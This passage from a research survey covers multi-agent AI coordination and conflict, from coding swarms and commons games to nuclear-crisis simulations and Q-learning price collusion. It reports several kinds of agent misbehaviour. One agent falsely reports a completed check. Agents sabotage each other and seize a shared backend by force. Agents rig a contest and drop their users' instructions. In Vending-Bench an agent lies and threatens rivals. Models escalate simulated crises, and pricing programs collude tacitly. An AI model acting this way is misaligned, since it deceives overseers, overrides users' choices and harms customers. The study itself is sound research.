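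Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that the swarm merged into the main version of the game by the end, and code sharing, which is the share of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote. It averaged code sharing over all the files an agent worked on, giving more weight to those in which the agent had written more of the code. For example, suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. Its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it had written half of each file, its score would be 0.5.

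Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked in the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but the median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so these agents avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a fair amount of code and also merged most of their changes.

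The prompts made little difference, which is surprising given that clearer roles had improved the ChatDev system. Every game was poor, with an interface people could not understand and a pace no human player could follow. Anthropic attributes this to the models' lack of taste in this area. A merged change is therefore not necessarily useful. The smallest swarm had ten agents, so the experiment cannot show whether one agent would have built a better game.

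*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) shows more directly why avoiding clashes is not enough. In each of its 652 programming tasks, based on 12 open-source libraries, two agents must each add a different feature to the same code. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution that passes all the tests, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the separate features conflict. The agents work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents passed 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent that added both features.

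Messages between the agents made merge conflicts less common but did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29% of cases, compared with 52% for the others, and messages that gave precise file names and line numbers also helped. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. One pair divided up the lines and still failed because the agents had never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Agents that each keep to their own files could easily fail in the same way.

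The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other worked as if that code would not exist. In 26%, communication broke down, for instance because a direct question got no answer. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. This failure is at least partly incompetence, since the agent did not finish its own work, but its partner could not have noticed because it had no access to the agent's copy of the code. Programmers in most real projects can fetch a colleague's unfinished branch and run it, so agents in such projects may do better.

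In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings another feature, part of this decline may occur simply because more features have to work at once. If the features succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would imply about 83% for each. The rate would then be 57% for three features and 47% for four, which is higher than the groups achieved.

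### Teams against single agents

A team can also do worse than a single agent because messages use up time and tokens that could have gone into the work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. To make the comparison fair, they gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the others, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined a lead with some discussion between members.

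Across all the tests, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the effect depended heavily on the task. On a benchmark of financial analysis, a team with a lead agent scored 0.631 and a single agent 0.349, a gain of 80.8%. The work divided naturally, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One task was to craft a wall from six blocks of stone. A single agent took three steps to look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could see the inventory. The agents' actions didn't clash, but they used their budget on messages about work that did not need dividing.

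The Minecraft result is therefore coordination overhead, not a clear case of miscoordination. The financial result is a good counterexample to the forecast that groups fail where one agent with the same budget succeeds.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to their 260 configurations and concluded that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a task set. This tendency is loose at best. On a benchmark of office tasks, single agents scored 0.629, yet teams that debated scored 5.6% higher. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, single agents scored 0.344, yet teams with a lead agent scored 19.2% lower. The command-line benchmark had only 20 tasks per configuration.

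Very weak models do not benefit from working in teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams of increasing size, each made of copies of one model. Teams of models with seven or eight billion parameters performed worse with each added member. Teams of models with about 70 billion parameters improved up to a certain size and then declined, sharply on reasoning tasks and less on tasks that mostly require knowledge.

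The broadest figures for systems that people have built come from MAST, in which Cemri and colleagues found that seven frameworks failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the breakdown from an earlier version of the data, with just over 200 runs. Faults in specifying the task and the agents' roles made up 42% of the failures, misalignment between agents 37%, and faults in checking the work 21%. In the later, larger dataset, the first category, renamed system design, makes up about 44%. These percentages are shares of the failures that annotators found, not of runs. Because there was no single agent for comparison, the 37% does not show how much miscoordination lowers performance. The breakdown does suggest that bad instructions cause at least as much trouble as poor coordination in systems of this kind.

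### Whether better models coordinate better

Much of the evidence suggests that more capable models coordinate better. The collaboration tax fell steadily with capability across all 11 models that Sun and colleagues tested, and newer Claude models merged far more of their changes than older ones. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, performance rose with model intelligence.

Li and colleagues found no such pattern. In their tests, neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group would do. Versions of GPT-5 did not substantially outperform the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini in groups, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67%. Li and colleagues tested 2025 models from four companies, whereas Anthropic tested only its own. Volunteering and requesting facts may depend more on how a company trains its models than on general ability. Most of the improvement Anthropic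 found also comes from a single model, and even Mythos 5 groups scored about 15 points below one agent with all the facts.

The gap between a team and a single agent can also widen as models improve, because a higher single-agent score leaves more room for the team to fall short. In *CooperBench*, the weaker Qwen models had a smaller gap than GPT-5 only because they also failed most of the tasks alone. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the single agent's score has not fallen.

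Some miscoordination has little to do with ability. A more capable agent is no better at guessing whether its partner will count rows from the top or the bottom if both are equally good and the two cannot communicate. Communication also requires more reading as groups grow. If 20 agents each have 50 pages of notes and must share everything, each agent has another 950 pages to read. Li and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the study had only a handful of tasks at those sizes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, teams used 58% to 515% more tokens than a single agent.

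Agents also need to know that there is something to ask about, and current models still do badly at this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* tested models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. The agents acted for different owners, but in the legal tasks they shared a goal. A lead agent had to produce a document with help from two to four specialists, each holding files the others could not see. The lead had a directory of its colleagues, but whether it contacted them depended mostly on whether the task named the files they held. When it did not, lead agents often contacted nobody. They also frequently submitted their work before replies had arrived, more often in larger teams. One agent working on an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data, although both files were with colleagues it had never contacted.

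## Conflict between agents with incompatible goals

Everyone involved in those legal tasks wanted the same document, and the lead agents lost out because they didn't ask. Agents that act for people with different aims may also have reasons to obstruct one another.

Conflict is a loss that agents could have avoided by reaching an agreement. If two agents bid for the last ticket to a concert, one of their owners will miss it whatever the agents agree. But if both agents send so many bids that the seller's website crashes and neither gets the ticket, the loss was avoidable, because each would have done better to toss a coin for it. Two shops in a price war also lose profits they could have kept by agreeing, but that agreement would be collusion, and their customers would pay for it through higher prices.

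### Why agents fight when they could settle

Suppose two agents dispute something worth 100 to each. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning and loses 20 either way, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each. An even split is worth 50 to each, so both would do better to settle. Hammond and colleagues name uncertainty about the other side and the inability to make binding promises as two major causes of damaging conflict.

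If one agent privately knows that it would win 80% of the time, fighting is worth 60 to it, so it will refuse an even split. It can say that it is likely to win, but a weak agent would make the same claim to get a better deal, so the other side has little reason to believe it.

Promises matter when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose both sides know that one agent's chance of winning a fight will rise to 90% next month. That agent may offer an even split today, but if it can reopen the deal later, the other agent will have almost no bargaining power, because fighting will then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to the other agent. Fighting today is worth 30 to the other agent, so it looks better than trusting the offer.

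Agents can also fight because they misread each other. An agent that mistakes a rival's routine action for an attack may retaliate, giving the rival a real attack to respond to. A truthful explanation could end the fight, since neither side wanted it.

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by taking more whatever the others do, but the group ends up worse off when they all do so. The prisoner's dilemma over a shared server is one example, and the classic case is shared natural resources. Such conflicts can arise without secrets, shifting odds or misunderstandings.

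### A lake shared by five fishers

A lake holds 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers separately decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to a limit of 100 tons.

| Catch per fisher | Fish left | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 12 | 40 | 80 |
| 15 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

If each fisher takes 10 tons a month, they can fish indefinitely and catch 600 tons a year between them. At 15 tons each, the stock halves by the next month, and the lake can't supply 15 tons each again. At 12 tons each, the stock falls to 80 tons and then to 40, and the fishers empty the lake in the third month with a total catch of 160 tons.

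Each fisher is still tempted to take more. If one catches 15 tons while the others keep to 10, next month's stock is 90. The group can refill the lake by catching only 8 tons each in the second month. The fisher who took 15 then ends up 3 tons ahead, having gained 5 and lost 2. The other four have lost 2 tons each, and the group has lost 5 in total.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this lake into a test called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. If the stock fell below 5, it could not recover. The paper applied the same arithmetic to a shared pasture and a polluted river, and ran each scenario five times per model for up to 12 simulated months. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, keeping the resource alive for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, followed by Claude 3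 Opus with 46.7%. Most of the smaller models destroyed the resource in the first month.

Much of this failure was probably incompetence. Even the best models chose a sustainable harvest no more than 30% of the time when asked how much to take without any group interaction. Agents that overfish a lake on their own would likely do the same in a group of five. Groups survived four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a sentence stating the most that every agent could take without shrinking the stock.

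Removing the monthly discussion raised overuse by about a fifth. In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the catches became much less equal. But in one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These models are now old, and later ones appear to handle a commons better, though only if no agent has special power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120 that also doubled each round, up to its starting size. Five of the six models in the main results kept the pool from collapsing for 12 rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in two runs out of five.

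The game was also easier than GovSim. An agent earned one point for every $3 it took, but everyone also earned points from money left in the pool, so taking $3 reduced the agent's own share by 0.75 points. The immediate net gain was only 0.25 points. GPT-4o, which had failed in almost half of its GovSim runs, succeeded every time here, so better models can't be the whole explanation.

Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the other three had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who could take no more than the others were allowed to, or a "king", who could take everything that remained. On average, the survival rate fell by 53% with a boss and by 77% with a king. GPT-5 groups preserved the pool in every run among equals and with a boss, but in none with a king. All four agents ran on the same model, so the change came from their positions. Each condition had five runs, so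 the figures for single models are rough, but nearly every model did worse under a king. Agents in real codebases often have unequal permissions, and tests among equals would not reveal this problem.

The shared resource may be computing capacity. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted 117 jobs.

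### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

In early tests, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperated less than other models, even though everyone gains from cooperation.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player gets back only 50 of the 100 points it contributes, but if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200. The researchers ran this one-round game 100 times with each model and counted how often it contributed.

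| Model without explicit reasoning | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same model with extended thinking | 93 |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so a second test is more informative. When GPT-4o had to split its decision into five or six steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

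In a game played once, the textbook choice for a selfish player is to keep its points, and o1 mostly did so. This worked badly over ten rounds, with groups of four o1 agents earning 740 points on average and groups of four GPT-4o agents earning 3,932. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents by free-riding on their contributions, and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less.

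*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a less uniform pattern in a longer game, with seven agents and 15 rounds. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal. Agents started each round with 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and o1-mini only 5.4.

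When the researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, its average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, so the results do not fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. Yet earnings fell, from 43.7 tokens per round to 41.5 and then 37.0. At the highest effort, agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have earned if nobody had contributed. The likely reason for the decline is punishment, which cost the punisher one token and the target three, and which o3-mini used more relative to rewards at higher effort.

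The split between cooperative ordinary models and selfish reasoning models is less clear among more recent models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each agent to maximise its own points. In games played once, the newer models almost always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning turned off. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, well below the 95% that Li and Shirado recorded for it in a prisoner's dilemma. The prompts differed in several ways, but the instruction to maximise points probably accounts for some of the difference.

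A model that defects in a single round may still cooperate with some partners. In the repeated game in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about five times as much with generous partners as with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation. Such agents can sustain cooperation with one another, but they may get stuck in retaliation if an early move looks hostile.

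Tewolde and colleagues therefore changed the rules of the game but kept the agents' selfish instructions. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If the players sign a contract that makes a defector give the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its victim with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve the same without transferring points. It plays for anyone who asks, cooperating if both players have asked and defecting if only one has. If one player has asked, the other gets 2 points by asking too and at most 1 by refusing.

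The agents had to propose their own contracts and mediators and vote on them. On a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates, the average mix of models scored 0.07 with no mechanism to support cooperation. Contracts raised this to 0.80, mediators to 0.70, and repeated play against the same partner to 0.59. Showing agents the past behaviour of new partners raised it to only 0.32, or 0.23 when they could also see the histories of those partners' earlier partners. Full cooperation can provably be an equilibrium under repetition, contracts, mediators and the more detailed kind of reputation, so the differences among these four come mostly from how well the models used them.

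They also simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. With no contract, mediator or repetition, this selection removed the more cooperative models and pushed the score down to 0.02. With any one of the three in place, it pushed the score to 0.99 or above. Whether selection makes agents less cooperative, as forecast, therefore depends on the rules under which they compete. Contracts and mediators need someone to enforce them, and most public codebases have no one to do this.

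### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic instructed three Claude agents to rewrite the same backend, each in a different language. Their instructions were incompatible, and they also mistook one another's changes for deliberate obstruction, which led to sabotage.

Anthropic sorted the 120 runs per model into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out of the system, in passivity if all but one agent gave up, and in a truce only if all three agreed on a way to end the dispute. The rest never settled. For Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle, while Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached one of the three endings within two hours.

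The 98% figure somewhat overstates how well Mythos 5 did, because in some of its runs, and in some with Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then undid what it had done before the truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner.

Truces tended to follow when agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. The three languages were still incompatible, so the mistaken belief that others meant harm must have caused much of the fighting. Agents can apparently correct that belief through ordinary messages. It would take less effort to have each agent announce its task before touching a shared system, though the experiment did not test this.

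Agents that reach a truce can still fail the people they work for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and give the backend to whichever language performed best. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem fair to the others but that Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions.

The backend could use only one language, so some users were bound to be disappointed. But the agents that held a speed contest chose that criterion without asking their users. A user might have wanted TypeScript because her team already knew it, and a speed test would have ignored that reason. The sabotage was avoidable and ending it helped everyone, but the choice of language belonged to the users or to whoever was in charge of the backend. Agents that stop and ask that person, as some did, serve their users better than agents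 that hold a contest, yet both outcomes count as truces.

Training agents to stick to their instructions more firmly could make conflict between them worse. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a case from Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing simulated businesses. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and refuse to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and some training specific to business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. Anderson argues that developers want agents that others can't talk out of their task but that will back down before a dispute becomes destructive, though nobody yet knows how to train for both.

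### Simulated military crises

Hammond and colleagues describe an early war game by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which agents controlled eight nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, including arms races, even when the scenario began neutrally and peaceful options were available.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated 21 nuclear crises between two rival powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, the two sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could do something else. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

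Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war only once, and accidents turned two already severe GPT-5.2 attacks into it. Eight of the 30 actions involved conceding something, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

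The announcements did little to prevent this because the players did not have to follow them. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of force, but at middle levels, where the nuclear options began, it went further than announced in 70% of cases. Its opponents had a record of these moves but did not adjust to them.

Accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games, added to the confusion because the other side could not tell them from deliberate attacks. Some players exploited this. In one game, Claude reasoned that its earlier accident would make a deliberate nuclear threat look like part of a plan.

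GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost every game without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and its median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. Game theory partly explains this, since the threat of later retaliation deters less as the last round approaches. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

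The models may have been playing a part. A model asked to lead a nuclear power through a crisis has been trained on many thrillers and books on nuclear strategy, and it may write what a leader in one of them would do. Payne's scenarios give some reason to think so. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable and told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and models then gave both points as reasons for being aggressive. Every game also had a winner, so a concession brought a player closer to losing, while no real city was at risk. The rates of nuclear use are therefore poor evidence of what these models would advise a real government to do.

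Role-play can't explain everything. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models and national security experts both responded to an imaginary US–China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive. The models were also very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, which supports the role-play objection. But this sensitivity is also a risk, because owners of real agents will give them roles, rivals and deadlines too, often without thinking about the effect.

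The backend experiment is a better answer to the objection, because the agents fought even though their prompts contained no enemies, leaders or threats. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, some models took advantage of the others even though their prompts set no goal. A direct test would keep Payne's payoffs and the number of options the same but replace the nuclear powers with, for example, two firms that share a data centre. If the models then made concessions, the military story would have caused much of the escalation.

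## Tacit collusion and Q-learning pricing programs

Pricing software might keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Researchers have tested this mostly with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error. Unlike language models, Q-learning programs cannot send messages, and a researcher can read each program's whole strategy from a table, which makes it easier to find out why prices are high.

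### Three explanations for a high price

Suppose two hotels on the same street each charge €150 a night, although competition would bring the price down to €110. The owners may have met and agreed on €150. Or they may never have spoken, but each expects the other to match any price cut and so sees no gain in cutting. Or neither may have tested a lower price properly. One owner might have tried €130 once, in a week when few people were travelling, and wrongly concluded that the lower price was less profitable.

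A guest pays €150 in all three cases, but the price is more secure in some than in others. If nobody has properly tried a lower price, a single owner could bring it down with one good experiment. That experiment would fail if the other owners retaliate against price cuts, because it would only confirm that cutting is unprofitable.

Economists usually call the first case explicit collusion and the second tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) follows the economist Joseph Harrington in defining collusion as requiring strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting. Other papers use the word more loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies "algorithmic collusion" to any price above the competitive level, so two papers can find the same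 prices and disagree about whether the programs colluded.

In a 2008 experiment, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce, and the programs held back output, which raised prices. They held back even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs cannot punish a rival, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that they had failed to learn the best strategy rather than colluded.

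### A market with two sellers

Calvano and colleagues built a market with two sellers, each with one product that costs 1 to make and has a quality of 2. Buyers choose one of the products or nothing, and buying nothing has a quality of 0. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The 0.25 measures how different the products are. With a smaller number, more buyers would switch over a small price gap. The final 1 represents buying nothing. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

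A seller that raises its price slightly earns more from each remaining buyer but loses some buyers. If it acts alone, it loses them both to its rival and to the option of buying nothing, and its best price satisfies

p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q).

Both sellers satisfy this equation at the Nash price, which is 1.473. If the sellers raise their prices together, they lose buyers only to the option of buying nothing, and the price that maximises their joint profit satisfies

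p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − 2q),

which gives 1.925. At that price, 27% of buyers buy nothing, compared with 6% at the Nash price.

If B charges 1.925, A's most profitable price for a single round is 1.662.

| Prices | A's share of buyers | B's share | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 47% | 47% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 36% | 36% | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| A charges 1.662, B charges 1.925 | 62% | 22% | 0.412 | 0.201 |

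The profits have the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma over the shared server. Undercutting gains A about 0.074 once. If B then charges the Nash price for ever, A can do no better than charge it too, and loses about 0.115 in every later round. With discount factor δ, keeping the high price is at least as good when

0.3375 / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.4117 + δ × 0.2229 / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.39.

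Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95. Charging 1.925 forever is then worth 6.75 to A, while undercutting once and then competing forever is worth 4.65. Even a single round at the Nash price would deter undercutting if δ is at least about 0.65. Tacit collusion is therefore easily possible in this market, but the calculation does not show whether programs that start with no knowledge of the market will learn to collude.

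### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of profit estimates. In this market, each row stands for the two prices charged in the previous round and each column for a price the program could charge now. The sellers can choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the program's estimate of its total discounted future profit if it charges that price in that situation and chooses well afterwards.

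1. It finds the row for the last two prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row, and occasionally charges a random price to explore.
3. It observes its own profit and its rival's price, which determine the next row.
4. It updates the cell it has just used.

The update rule is

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets. Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 in the last round, and the program now tries 1.66 and earns 0.41. The cell for this choice held 6.00, and the highest value in the next row is 5.60. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.60) = 5.96. The undercut earned a good profit, but its value fell because it led to a row with low values. If the rival retaliates often enough, the value may drop below that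 of charging 1.93, and the program will then stop undercutting, even though the rival never stated a threat.

The programs explore less over time. In the version Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the chance that a program set a random price was 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. A lone Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy if it explores enough. But two programs that learn at once keep changing each other's environment, and nobody has proved that they will settle on fixed strategies.

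### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and ran 1,000 sessions with each. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any row had changed for 100,000 rounds. In practice, nearly all sessions settled in this way.

They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − Nash profit).

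At a Δ of 0 the sellers earn only the competitive profit, and at 1 they earn as much as a monopolist would from both products. The average Δ was between 70% and 90% across all the combinations, and 85% in the version studied closely, which corresponds to a profit of about 0.320 per seller. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The programs priced much more competitively when threats could not work. With δ at 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39, the profit gain was 16%. Because the Nash price was not one of the 15 available prices, a seller that rounded it up to the next one would already show a gain of 12%. Programs without memory also gained little. This is good evidence that future profits played some part in the high prices. However, changing δ also changes how a program learns, and the gain rose slightly as δ fell further.

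To test directly for punishment, Calvano and colleagues let a pair of programs settle, then forced one to undercut the other for a single round. Otherwise, both programs followed their learned strategies. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. A rival that had been charging 1.78 dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the undercut. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it reduced the discounted profit of the program that undercut by 3% to 4% on average.

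### Whether the price cuts are punishments

Strategies other than retaliation followed by forgiveness can also make a price drop and recover after a forced undercut. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed this in *Artificial Collusion* using a version of the market with only two prices, where they could examine the strategies in full. Many of the high prices in that market did not come from collusive equilibria.

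Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) studied the question with all 15 prices in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs and then switched learning off, so that every test measured the same fixed strategies. The pairs' average price was 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The 85% in the original paper is an index of profit, not price. If both sellers charge a price 67% of the way up, about 1.775, their profit gain is about 86%, so the replication closely reproduced the original result.

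The forced undercut had the same effect as before. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices then returned to their old level. A seller has little obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more. This does not completely rule out punishment, because a strategy may respond this way to any departure from the usual price.

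Prices return because of how the tables are structured. With learning off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so from any starting point prices must eventually settle into a constant pair or a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same place, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues saw the same in 92% of their sessions but read it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also noted that small price cuts led both programs to cut further before recovering, which is hard to explain as a mechanical return. However, tables filled with random numbers also brought prices back 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs, though they took almost three times as long. Training clearly contributed something, but a return by itself is poor evidence of a threat.

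Punishment in the economic sense must make undercutting unprofitable, and it did so for single-round undercuts in 92% of the pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable plan against each rival's fixed strategy, allowing deviations over many rounds, and found that it would raise a program's profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained under rules closer to the original, the gain was 10.4%. A rival with good information could therefore profit from breaking the arrangement, perhaps by finding price cuts that the other program barely reacts to.

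Calvano and colleagues reported that their programs gave up only 0.2% of profit on average, and that in about half the sessions each program's strategy was a best reply to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original calculation allowed only one price change before the program returned to its own strategy. If so, both results can be right, and running both calculations on the same pairs would settle the question.

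Most of the programs also did not respond to a credible threat from an unfamiliar opponent. When the researchers paired them with a program that charged the high price until its rival undercut it and charged the Nash price from then on, 77% undercut it within four rounds. The table is large enough to hold such a rule, since the researchers wrote one into it by hand, but training had not produced one. In this market, the Q-learning programs fit the definition of tacit collusion only in part, because their responses to price cuts make the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable, but a seller that plans further ahead would still gain from undercutting.

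Q-learning programs can learn a proper punishment strategy in other settings. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), for example, the program settled on a rule that punishes a deviation for one round and rewards mutual cooperation.

### High prices by mistake

Programs can also keep prices high because they have not learned that a lower price would earn more. Suppose a program tries 1.66 while its rival happens to be exploring at 1.43. The program earns about 0.17, whereas it would have earned 0.41 at the same price against a rival charging 1.93. If it rarely tries 1.66 again, its table will keep a low value for that price.

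John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested a remedy for high prices. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value estimate for the price the program charged. Their version also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated those estimates too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that prices then fell to the competitive level. These programs maximized only current profit, so tacit collusion could not have been an equilibrium for them, and high prices under the ordinary rule must have been mistakes. The experiment is weaker evidence about programs that also count future profit, because their high prices could come from tacit collusion. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also suspected that too little exploration caused high prices, and questioned whether a forced one-round price cut can reveal a punishment strategy.

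In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the programs of Asker and his co-authors explored mechanically. When every cell in a program's Q-table starts with a very high value, each use of a cell lowers its value, so the program moves on to another price without choosing at random. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. But when they tried the mechanical method in 2020, it produced almost perfect collusion, more than in their main result. A very high profit gain can therefore be a sign of poor learning.

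Pricing programs can also reach high prices without threats. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe one way this happens, which they call spontaneous coupling. Two programs that learn at the same time make related errors, because each one's profit depends on both prices. For example, if both happen to try a low price together, both record a poor result and go back to the high one, even though either would have earned more by cutting its price alone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) states mathematical conditions under which Q-learning programs charge the high price whatever their rival does. It also states conditions under which they pose a real threat, switching permanently to the competitive price after an undercut.

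Customers lose the same amount in either case, but the difference affects what would bring prices down. A third seller that tries lower prices would quickly expose a mistake, but might provoke a price war if the programs really punish undercutting.

### Long training, many prices and unfamiliar rivals

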